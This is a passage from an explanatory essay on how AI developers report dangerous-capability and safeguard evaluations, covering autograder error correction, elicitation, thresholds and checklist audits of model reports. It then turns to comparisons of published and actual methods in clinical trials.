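The correction divides by zero if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which means the grader is guessing. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the correction magnifies small errors. With a sum of 1.1, each percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. The correction can also give a negative rate. That would happen here if the observed rate were 10%, because this grader should flag 15% of answers even when none are harmful. A negative rate may be due to chance in a small sample, or it may mean that the error rates are wrong.

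Wrong error rates are the most serious problem in practice, because developers often measure them on a different set of answers. The invented developer did this. Only about 20 of the released version's 300 answers are harmful, so most of the 100 harmful answers the virologists marked must have come from elsewhere, such as the version without safeguards. The corrected rate would be zero if the specificity on the released version's 300 answers were really 80%, and 12.5% if it were 90%.

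Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works on a new set of answers if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad, but they often depend on more than that. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same graders mark two small models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on one model's answers and 1.38 on the other's. Fiedler also found a case where correcting both models' scores with shared error rates confidently ranked the worse model higher. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with human labels and found that the graders' accuracy varied with the model under test, the kind of attack and the topic. Its human labellers saw only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, so the sample probably contained more hard cases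 than usual, though a developer testing its safeguards cares about those cases.

The best protection is to measure the error rates on the model under test and to state the assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives the counts behind its grader's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), and states that its correction assumes both rates stay constant across all 65,704 pairs of items the grader classified. With only 300 answers, the invented developer could more simply pay the virologists to read them all.

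### How hard the testers tried

The 54% score also depends on elicitation. Suppose the model answered only 20 of the 48 questions correctly with the developer's first prompt. That is 42%, with a Wilson interval of 29% to 56%, which is entirely below the threshold. If the developer had stopped there, it would have concluded that the model lacked the skill. Instead, it spent two weeks improving the prompt on separate practice questions, and the score rose to 26 of 48.

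A reader who sees only "54%" can't tell whether it came from the first prompt tried or the best one. If it came from the first, a determined misuser might get much better results from the model. So when a developer uses a low score to rule out a danger, leaving out the elicitation details tends to make the model look safer than it is.

Leaving out the number of attempts can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer gives the model five attempts at each question and counts the question as correct if any attempt is right, and the score rises to 33 out of 48, or 69%. This score overstates the help a novice would get, because a novice with five different answers may not know which one to trust. A reader who doesn't know about the five attempts could take it as a clear failure to rule out the skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out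 that the way evaluators combine several attempts affects what the test measures, and that they should document the method they chose.

### With safeguards and without

On the same 48 questions, the released version refuses 27 and gets 12 right. A report that gave only this result would count the refusals as wrong answers and put the score at 25%, far below the threshold. The 54% is also not enough by itself, because it doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

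Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both without and with safeguards, since each supports a different decision. Results without safeguards approximate what someone could do after stealing the model, fine-tuning it or bypassing its refusals. If they show a dangerous ability, the company shouldn't release the model for anyone to download. Results with safeguards help to show whether the company can offer the model through its own service, where it controls access. These results give only a lower bound on the harm, because attackers keep finding new ways to bypass refusals.

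Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on chemistry questions related to weapons, so a capability test alone would not have distinguished them. But o1 complied with 10–15% of dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with about 50%. If 60% on the chemistry test counts as dangerous, OpenAI's priority for o1 should have been protecting the model from theft and malicious fine-tuning, while GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. The compliance figures come from only 39 requests, and the underlying capabilities had to be estimated from the released versions. Bowen and colleagues do not present the exercise as a safety assessment.

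Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal results are useful even if a model can't do anything dangerous, because they show whether the same safeguards could contain a more capable successor. They are responding to the objection that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. That objection is also weak when the capability result is inconclusive. The invented developer can't claim that its model lacks the skill, so its case for release rests largely on the safeguards.

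Another objection is that a version without refusals is dangerous if it leaks. Bowen and colleagues accept this but think strict access controls can deal with the risk.

The report should also say how many times the version "without safeguards" still refused. Companies use terms such as "low-refusal" without defining them, and a few refusals on a 48-question test can lower the score by several points.

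### Where the 60% came from

The threshold is also uncertain because it is measured. Suppose that 12 science undergraduates took the test and averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between individual scores. The 95% interval for their average is 52% to 68%, which includes the model's 54%. The baseline in McCaslin and colleagues' model answer is also uncertain, with 15 experts averaging 62% and an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Reporting the baseline as a single number makes the threshold look much more certain than it is.

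Omitting who took the test and under what conditions can mislead readers in either direction. If the "novices" were master's students in microbiology, 60% is too high for a novice baseline, and a model can score below it and still greatly help a real novice. If they were tired, unpaid or had no internet access, 60% is too low, and a harmless model may seem to match novices.

The novices and the model answered the same 48 questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. Part of the uncertainty in the difference between the scores should therefore cancel out, but only if people and models find the same questions hard. NIST analysed 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship between how hard the questions were for the models and how hard the question writers had rated them. The developer should compare the scores question by question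 before claiming any benefit from using the same questions.

### Fixing the threshold first

Suppose the developer also has scores for novices without internet access, who averaged 50%, and for experts, who averaged 75%. Each of the three averages would be a defensible threshold. A developer that chooses after seeing the 54% can pass its own test by picking 60% or 75% instead of 50%. It can do this without being dishonest, because the convenient choice will often seem the most reasonable. A reader who doesn't know when the developer chose its threshold can't tell whether the model could have failed. Leaving out when the threshold was chosen tends to make the model look safer, since developers usually want to release their models.

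The developer also needs to set the rule for applying the threshold. It could rule out the skill if the score is below 60%, or only if the whole interval is below 60%. With 48 questions and one run, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% would pass a little under half the time under the first rule, but only about 3% of the time under the second. However, a model whose true accuracy is 50% would pass the stricter rule only a third of the time. If the developer had done this calculation before the test, it would have seen that 48 questions were too few.

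*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which is separate from Dhar and colleagues' similarly named sheet, recommends publicly registering the methods, thresholds and decision rules after building the test but before using it, and recording the expected score and any deviations from the plan. The International Network describes preregistration as best practice, and its version includes approving a draft of the report before testing starts. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its planned interpretation when new information comes to light, as long as it discloses the change.

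### The same result, written twice

Here is the result in two sentences:

> The model scored 54% on an internal virology troubleshooting test, below our 60% rule-out threshold. The released version gave harmful answers to 20% of dangerous requests.

The first sentence is too reassuring and the second is too alarming, although every number in them is correct. Here is a version that a reader can check:

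> We tested whether the model can find the faulty step in a failed virology experiment. Two weeks before the first run, we gave a government institute our plan, which said that we would rule out the skill only if the whole 95% interval for the model's score was below 60%. The 60% threshold was the average score of 12 science undergraduates who had eight hours, internet access and a bonus for high scores (95% interval 52–68%). We used a version of the model without safeguards, which refused none of the 48 questions, each about a different experiment. We chose the prompt using 20 other questions, and allowed one attempt per question and no web search. Over ten runs, the model averaged 26 correct answers (54%; range 22–30). The 95% interval is 45–63%, allowing for both the choice of questions and run-to-run variation, so we cannot rule out the skill. On the same questions, the released version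 refused 27 and got 12 right. We also sent the released version 300 dangerous requests, without trying to get round its safeguards, and an autograder flagged 60 of the answers (20%) as harmful. Two virologists marked 200 other answers to check the autograder, which had flagged 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 15 of the 100 harmless ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated rate of harmful answers of about 7% (95% interval 0–16%). Most of the harmful answers in that check came from the version without safeguards, so the autograder's error rates may differ for the released version.

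## Scoring published reports against a checklist

Few published reports come close to the checkable version of the invented developer's result. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti measured how far three reports fell short. They used STREAM, which they had helped to write, to score the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

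### How the scoring works

For each criterion that applies to a benchmark, an analyst searches the report's text, tables and figures for the required details, decides whether the report meets the criterion fully, partly or not at all, and writes a brief rationale. A second analyst does the same independently. The criteria on interpretation get one mark for the whole report.

The three authors then met to compare marks. They settled disagreements by discussion where they could, and by majority vote in a few cases. Before finalizing the results, they sent each company's safety team a summary of its marks with the reasons, and considered any objections.

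The second analyst's main job is to catch what the first one missed, since a detail such as the number of runs may appear only in a footnote or a chart label. The written rationales let outsiders dispute a particular mark, which they couldn't do if they saw only the total. The company probably knows best where each detail is, and it has a right of reply, but STREAM gives credit only for what is in the report. The company can therefore point to a sentence the analysts overlooked, but it can't gain marks by explaining afterwards what its testers did.

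Reed and colleagues ran short of time, so only one analyst marked the Gemini 2.5 Pro report before all three authors met and discussed it in detail. People reviewing someone else's marks are probably less likely to find a detail the first analyst missed than people marking the report from scratch. Having only one initial marker matters more here than it would have for the other reports because Gemini's scored worst.

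Some criteria leave little room for disagreement, such as whether a report gives the number of questions. Elicitation is harder to score. If a developer writes that it used "custom prompts and up to ten attempts", one analyst may think this meets the minimum, while another may think it names a method without describing it. On a test with 20 applicable criteria, a half-point disagreement moves the score by 2.5 percentage points, so two analysts who differ by half a point on four criteria could end up ten points apart. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their marks. They don't report in the main text how often the analysts agreed before the meetings, so it is hard to know how large a gap between two reports' scores must be to matter. Analysts unfamiliar with STREAM would probably agree less often than three of its authors did.

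### What the three reports contained

The scoring used 23 criteria because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to one another, such as those for human and automatic marking. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by one or more reports for at least one test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly.

These totals combine the best mark that any test received on each criterion, so they describe a report that nobody published. Individual tests did much worse:

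| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 28–48% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 18–36% |
| Claude 4 | Laboratory biology tests (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and hazardous-knowledge tests (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 | 13–26% |

The last column gives the range of possible scores, calculated from the counts. A partly met criterion earns half a mark, so the lower figure is the score if the report met every counted criterion only partly. The higher figure is the score if it fully met as many as possible, up to eight, the most any test can have fully met. Even at the higher figure, none of these tests earned half the available marks.

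None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that an example question might reveal something hazardous or end up in a future model's training data, and that elicitation details might help attackers or competitors. They also suggest that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it hard to say in advance what would change their minds. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues also wanted to know what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

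Other gaps would have been easy to fill. A benchmark's original paper often gives the number of questions and the experts' scores, which a developer can copy. All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google gave confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic both included.

The companies published these reports in April, May and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so none of them was trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues chose the three partly because they were among the most detailed available. Other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about chemical and biological tests to score, so the typical report that spring was probably worse.

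### What the missing details hid

The virology test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, produced the most misleading result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report at the time would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this skill, although o3's score was about a quarter higher on the harder format.

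Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have been saturated, so that it no longer separated strong models. But OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But readers needed one more sentence about how the choice of format might affect the comparison, like the one OpenAI wrote in the same report about its open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

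The second case is Google's report, which lacked an expert baseline. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, which showed that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, all published before Google's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. These results are much more worrying, although the virology comparison favors the model because Gemini took the test in an easier format than the experts did. o3 scored 15 points higher in the easier format.

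Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". It said the questions covered biological weapons and specific steps in making them, but readers couldn't tell whether they asked for facts that anyone could look up or for a workable plan. Those two kinds of test would justify very different levels of concern. Reed and colleagues think that one example, with the dangerous parts removed, would have made this much clearer, and that publishing a single question carries little risk of spoiling the test. The small number of questions is also a weakness, because a model that got half of them right would have a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%.

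### Reports from 2026

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 report. Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but they warned that the three they examined might not represent current practice.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* website summarises 28 model reports as trading cards. The reports come from nine developers and were published between April 2025 and September 2026. Readers can use the site to compare the safety evidence for different models and look for gaps in the reporting. It lists the GPT-6 Astra report at 28,000 words, but a long report can still leave out the number of questions in an evaluation.

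Some developers now spread the evidence over several documents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* reports that Google DeepMind divides its public case for Gemini 3 Pro between a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. A grader would have to decide whether all three count as the model report. If only the model card counts, nothing in the supplement would earn credit under STREAM, and a company could score lower than before despite disclosing more.

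Readers also can't easily track a model family's results from one report to the next. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that readers should generally not compare its new scores directly with those in earlier reports, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Completeness scores can be compared across reports as long as the checklist stays the same.

Outside testers have published some of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that the testers received several versions of the model and presents results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". They also tested a "railfree" version, which they define as having neither system-level safeguards nor learned refusals, whereas some company reports refer to "low-refusal" versions without defining them. But the testers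 still had to trust that the launch candidate was representative.

In another pre-release report, on an OpenAI model, SecureBio gives a virology score of 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs, higher than the score of any human expert who took the test, and notes that the model refused no questions. A grader would probably give this high marks. But the interval must cover only the variation between runs, because the test would need thousands of questions for an interval this narrow to also allow for the choice of questions.

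### An audit of 100,000 benchmark results

Reading reports by hand is slow, and three reports are a small sample. *Evaluation Cards*, from a network of evaluation researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, uses software instead. The software gathers published results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers, matches different names for the same model, and checks whether certain fields are filled in. On 4 June 2026 the collection contained 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. The abstract gives 101,843 results, but none of the percentages below uses either total.

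The coalition first checked whether each result came with enough information to rerun the test. For most benchmarks it looked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Of 50,461 entries, each a model's result on one measure from one benchmark, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. For agentic benchmarks, where the model carries out a task over many steps, the coalition also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, and no entry had either. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields, while the outsiders had filled in 16.6%.

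These gaps matter for safety tests because the unreported settings can lower a score. A tight limit on output length may cut off a model before it reaches its answer, and a tight limit on steps may stop an agent halfway through a cyberattack exercise. If a developer uses the low score to rule out a danger, a reader who doesn't know the limits can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or was stopped by the limits.

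The coalition's second figure, a median documentation completeness of 10.7%, should be read with more caution. It means that the typical benchmark has three of 28 fields filled in. The fields include the benchmark's goals and known limitations, and many of them come from "benchmark cards", which another program compiles from each benchmark's paper and online pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card averaged 93% and the rest 11%. The median therefore falls among benchmarks without a card, where even one with an excellent paper would score about 11%. The low figure probably reflects gaps in the coalition's own collection as much as poor documentation.

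The third finding is that for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers can't check it against anyone else's. Several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure in 181 groups of results, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). The coalition also calculated this rate over all pairs with more than one reporting party, where it was only 7.2%. Many of those pairs probably have no comparable scores because the parties reported different measures. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unusual set of results.

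Some of that disagreement is noise, because the 5% cut-off doesn't allow for chance. With the run-to-run variance in Miller's example from the previous section, two runs of one model on a 100-question test would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. Other gaps are too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5's score on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported it. For Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so they may have tested different ones. The coalition acknowledges that its software can also mix up benchmarks that have ambiguous names, which would make disagreement look more common than it is.

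Most of these results are not from safety tests. The developer was the only source for just 0.8% of the safety benchmarks, a smaller share than for the other types, such as agentic benchmarks at 15.1%. That figure offers little reassurance about the dangerous-capability tests in model reports, because the collection contains only results that somebody contributed or that the software could gather. A private test like Anthropic's 33 questions is unlikely to be there, and no outsider could report a result on it anyway.

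### Academic papers

Independent researchers often leave out the same details as developers. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They first posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. Of their 112,303 search results, 18,574 met their criteria. They used an AI model to extract the details, and two human coders independently marked a sample of papers to check the model's work.

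Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and they may do much better with it on. Of the 524 full texts that tested such a model, only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether the mode was on. In abstracts, which are all that many readers see, the rate was 2.2%. Among 12,668 of the papers, the median paper tested a model estimated to be nearly a full generation behind the best available at the time.

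Disclosure varied greatly by item. Among the 4,766 papers with a readable full text, 71.9% described how the researchers prompted the model, where that applied, and 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of those testing a model that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether it had access to them. Among assessable papers, 1.2% disclosed every applicable setting, although the rate rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% named the model version but 6.3% disclosed whether the model had web access.

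Full texts were found for only about a quarter of the papers, and those may not be typical. Few of the papers were about dangerous capabilities. But anyone who relies on academic work to check a developer's results should first check whether the tests used the reasoning mode and tools, because a test without them may badly understate what the current product can do.

### Scores for whole companies

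Several well-known scores grade companies rather than reports. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), no company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety plans from 0% to 100% and gives 10% to a plan that barely mentions a topic. STREAM would usually give no credit for a bare mention, so percentages from different schemes can't be compared directly.

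The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest of these to a reporting score. It rates companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. This third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

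The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a change in scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year the index changed its original criteria. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

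Companies have much more influence over this score than they had over the STREAM marks. They can submit their own transparency report and publish new information in it, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to such disclosures. In 2025, seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Companies that wrote their own and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the index.

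The index described in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covered o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Its findings on evaluations resemble those of Reed and colleagues. Companies published many test results but explained little about their methods, and usually gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the tests.

Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap, like tuning on the final questions, tends to raise the score. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore still reassuring, but on a test of honesty the overlap could make the model look safer than it is.

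## What unreported methods turned out to be in clinical trials

A checklist score can't show whether testers took a precaution that their report doesn't mention. Medical researchers have studied the same problem by finding clinical trials whose published papers leave out a precaution, then looking for it in the protocol (the plan written before the trial) or the organisers' files, or asking the people who ran the trial. In some of these studies nearly every trial had used the precaution, but in one the protocols confirmed it for only 16% of trials.

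### Three safeguards

Most of these studies focus on allocation concealment, which keeps the staff who enrol patients from seeing the next entry on the random list of treatments. Pildal's doctoral thesis, *Protection against bias in randomised clinical trials and meta-analyses* (2005), gives the example of a properly random list posted on a bulletin board. If a doctor who favours the new drug sees that the next patient would get the old one, he can claim to be too busy to enrol a patient who is likely to do well. The new drug then gets more of the healthier patients and looks better than it is. To prevent this, a trial can require doctors to enrol each patient before contacting a central office for the assignment. Even this can fail. Pildal mentions investigators who rang the office and asked for several assignments at once.

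After treatments are assigned, blinding keeps people from knowing who got which one, so that their expectations don't affect the care or the measurements. It can apply to patients, carers, the people who assess the results and the statisticians. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the checklist, notes that blinding isn't always possible, though concealment is. A surgeon, for example, knows which operation they performed.

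Intention-to-treat analysis compares patients in the groups they were originally assigned to, even if some never finished the treatment. The thesis's review of trials that gave antibodies to patients with sepsis shows why this matters. Some patients may die before they complete the course. If researchers drop them from the treatment group but keep similar patients in a comparison group that had no course to complete, the treatment will seem to save lives.

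That review also shows how much can depend on unreported methods. Pildal and her co-authors combined 21 trials and found that treated patients were 23% less likely to die. But the four trials with all three safeguards showed no benefit, while the other 17 showed a 39% reduction in deaths. All four had counted as lower quality until their investigators answered questions about their methods. Someone using only the published reports would have had no high-quality trials to compare with the rest.

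### Trials run by established cancer groups

Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, studied all the large late-stage trials that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group had finished since its foundation in 1968. The group was a publicly funded network of more than 260 cancer institutions in the United States and Canada. The researchers found 58 papers on 56 of the trials and extracted the same details from the papers and the protocols. The group's statistical centre checked the data.

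| Precaution | Trials that took it | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | 100% | 41% (42% in the abstract) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 83% | 69% |
| Calculating in advance how many patients the trial needed | 76% | 16% |
| Defining the outcomes clearly in advance | 76% | 10% |
| Setting acceptable error rates in advance | 74% | 10% |
| Accounting for patients who dropped out | 91% | 91% |

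The papers fully reported patient dropouts, but most didn't describe how the trials were planned. Every trial had adequate allocation concealment because the group assigned patients centrally. Central assignment may also be why the group's researchers didn't think to mention concealment.

These researchers worked under unusually close supervision. Before a trial could start, its protocol was reviewed by the group's members, its headquarters and the National Cancer Institute, the government body that funds the group. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that such a select sample may not represent other trials. Two of them worked in the group's statistical unit, so they were not entirely independent of it.

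Handoll (2004) agreed that reporting and method are different in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, a letter in the *British Medical Journal*. But she objected that an established, motivated and informed group is likely to design its trials well and follow the designs, and that trial methods are not good in every discipline. If so, the study shows that good researchers can write poor reports, but it doesn't show how often poor reports come from good researchers.

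Two more letters under the same title responded to another article, which had argued that trials may be better than their reports indicate. Vlassov (2004) suggested that authors also leave out unattractive details to make their reports look better, so it is safer to rely only on what a report clearly states. Brewer (2004) called it dangerous to assume that researchers followed their protocol exactly.

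The largest study of this kind, *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials* (Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues, 2012), examined 429 trials from eight cancer groups sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, including the group that Soares and colleagues studied. Again, the methods were good but poorly reported. Several researchers worked on both studies, so this one is more an extension of the earlier result than an independent check.

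Mhaskar and colleagues also asked whether trials with weaker methods find larger treatment effects. According to Pildal, earlier research had found that trials without clearly reported concealment exaggerate the benefit of a treatment by roughly 20–30% on average. In the 429 trials, poorly reported concealment was associated with a 6% exaggeration and poorly reported blinding with a 24% exaggeration. When the researchers instead sorted the trials by the methods that protocols or papers showed were planned or used, they found no significant association between methods and effects.

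The result has two weaknesses. If nearly all 429 trials had good methods, there were few bad ones to compare them with, so a real association would be hard to detect. The direction of the blinding result is also puzzling. In Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues' conference abstract, *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, the ratio comparing the two sets of trials is 0.94 for concealment and 1.24 for blinding. The abstract describes both as exaggeration, even though they are on opposite sides of 1.

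Vale, Tierney and Burdett (2013), in *Can trial quality be reliably assessed from published reports of cancer trials*, had better evidence of what researchers did. They had already collected the original patient records from cancer trials for 13 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. They judged the risk of bias in 95 of the trials from the publications alone, then again with the protocols, forms the investigators had filled in, and the patient records. From the publications alone, they judged concealment adequate in 40 trials and unclear in 55. With the extra material, 49 of those 55 were judged adequate, six remained unclear, and none was judged inadequate.

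The biggest change was in selective reporting, where researchers publish only some of the outcomes they measured. Vale and colleagues judged from the publications that 48 trials had a high risk of this. The number fell to five with the extra material, partly because they could look up missing outcomes in the patient records, which someone who has only the paper can't do.

Vale and colleagues also worked out the effect of discarding trials with unclear methods, as the standard guidance for medical reviewers then recommended in most cases. Judged from the publications alone, five of the 13 meta-analyses would have had no trials left. Another would have kept two of its 14 trials and 338 of its 3,995 patients, too few to reach a conclusion. Even with the extra material, about a third of the 95 trials still had an unclear risk of bias overall. They point out that cancer trials tend to be fairly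 well conducted, so in other fields publications may be a less reliable guide to the methods used, or may more often indicate poor ones.

### Asking the researchers

Devereaux and colleagues studied trials from outside these cancer groups. In *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment* (2004), they contacted the researchers who ran 105 trials and got answers about 98. For 55% of the 98, the paper didn't mention whether the researchers had concealed the allocation. When asked, 96% of those researchers said they had concealed it.

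The answers about blinding varied much more. Among trials whose papers didn't say whether a given group was blinded, the authors reported blinding:

- the people who assessed outcomes in 79%
- care providers in 65%
- data collectors in 65%
- data analysts in 50%
- patients in 20%

What readers can infer from an omission depends on what is missing. Only 26% of the papers failed to say whether patients were blinded. Researchers who have gone to the trouble of making a convincing placebo will usually mention it, so if a paper doesn't, there probably wasn't one. By contrast, 96% of the papers didn't say whether the data analysts were blinded, so readers can infer little about any particular trial from that omission.

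Pildal and her colleagues describe two other surveys, with very different results. Hill and colleagues (2002) sent a questionnaire to the investigators of 32 trials with unclear concealment, and estimated that 78% had adequate concealment. That estimate depends on the investigators' memories, and on assumptions about the 20% who didn't reply. In an older survey of breast cancer trials, Liberati and colleagues telephoned the investigators of 47 trials with unclear concealment, and only 11 (23%) had used an adequate method.

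*The Quality of Reporting of Orthopaedic Randomized Trials* (Chan and Bhandari, 2007) provides a test of Handoll's point that other disciplines may have weaker methods. The study covered 87 orthopaedic trials from eight journals, 73 of which had unclear concealment. Chan and Bhandari surveyed the trials' authors, and 43 replied. Among the replies, 41% of the unclear trials had adequate concealment (95% confidence interval 25% to 58%). The true figure may be lower, because researchers who had concealed allocation properly were probably more willing to reply. Chan and Bhandari conclude that readers shouldn't assume an unreported safeguard was absent. That is fair, but most of the unclear trials they received replies about lacked adequate concealment.

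Interviews can also show that a safeguard reported in a paper was never used. For *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009), Wu, Li and colleagues had trained interviewers phone researchers whose Chinese papers described their studies as randomised. Of the 2,235 studies whose authors answered, only 207 (9%) had properly randomised their patients. In 1,913 cases the authors didn't fully understand what randomisation required, and in the other 115 they understood it but used the label anyway. These authors were willing to describe methods that disqualified their own trials, probably because most of them didn't realise the methods weren't randomisation.

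The trials of new drugs awaiting approval were the only group in which every trial was properly randomised. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese drug regulator, which had to approve the design before such a trial could begin.

### Every kind of trial in Copenhagen

Pildal, Chan and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols*, used protocols that local ethics committees had on file because they had to approve trials in Copenhagen and neighbouring Frederiksberg. They included all the trials approved in 1994 and 1995 whose results were later published, except those in dentistry, which gave them 102 trials. This avoided both the narrow choice of trials and the reliance on investigators' memories. Nobody judged both the paper and the protocol of the same trial.

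By strict criteria, concealment was unclear in 96 of the 102 published reports. The protocols for those 96 trials showed adequate concealment in 15 (16%) and inadequate concealment in one, and were also unclear in the other 80. By looser criteria, concealment was unclear in 83 reports, and the protocols showed it was adequate in 33 of those trials (40%).

The 16% is the share of trials whose protocols described adequate concealment, and the share that had it could be much higher. If the researchers followed their protocols, between 15 and 95 of the 96 trials had adequate concealment, depending on what happened in the 80 with unclear protocols. The result is therefore compatible with the 96% that Devereaux and colleagues found. Pildal and colleagues suggest that the unclear protocols often reflect poor safeguards, but acknowledge that their data don't prove it.

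The protocols did reveal some weaknesses. In 14 trials, the protocol stated the block size, which is the number of patients after which the groups must be equal again. If staff know that each block of four has two patients in each group, and the first two patients both got the new drug, they know that the next two won't. In another 38 protocols, the clinic kept each patient's treatment in an envelope or something similar, so that doctors could look it up in an emergency. Only one of these protocols described the envelopes as opaque. If the other envelopes weren't, staff could have read the treatment by holding them up to a strong light, although nobody knows whether anyone did.

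If some of the trials with unclear concealment were sound, the others must be more biased than the average exaggeration of 20–30% suggests. For example, if the average is 25%, measured by comparing the odds of a bad outcome, and 40% of the trials had good concealment and no bias, the other 60% would have to exaggerate by about 38%.

Twenty years later, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on writing trial protocols, still cites a study of Danish protocols in which more than half did not adequately describe concealment, though ethics committees had approved them. An internal document is more informative than a published paper only if it includes the relevant details.

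Protocols also describe what researchers planned, which they may later change. The protocol and paper gave conflicting accounts of the concealment method in only four of the 102 trials. Hróbjartsson, Pildal and colleagues (2009), in *Reporting on blinding in trial protocols and corresponding publications*, likewise found that descriptions of blinding in 73 Danish trials were often inadequate but rarely contradictory. Outcomes change much more often. *Evidence for the selective reporting of analyses and discrepancies in clinical trials* cites a review in which 40% to 62% of studies had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome between the protocol and the paper. A protocol is therefore better evidence of how a trial assigned its patients than of which results the researchers chose to emphasise.

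### Whether a higher completeness score means a better trial

In *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (2002), Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues scored 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials for completeness on a 25-item scale based on the CONSORT checklist. They then compared the scores with three signs of a good method: concealment, appropriate blinding and intention-to-treat analysis.

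| | 23 low-scoring reports | 18 high-scoring reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 9 | 18 |
| Adequate concealment | at most 1 (unclear in the rest) | 8 (44%) |
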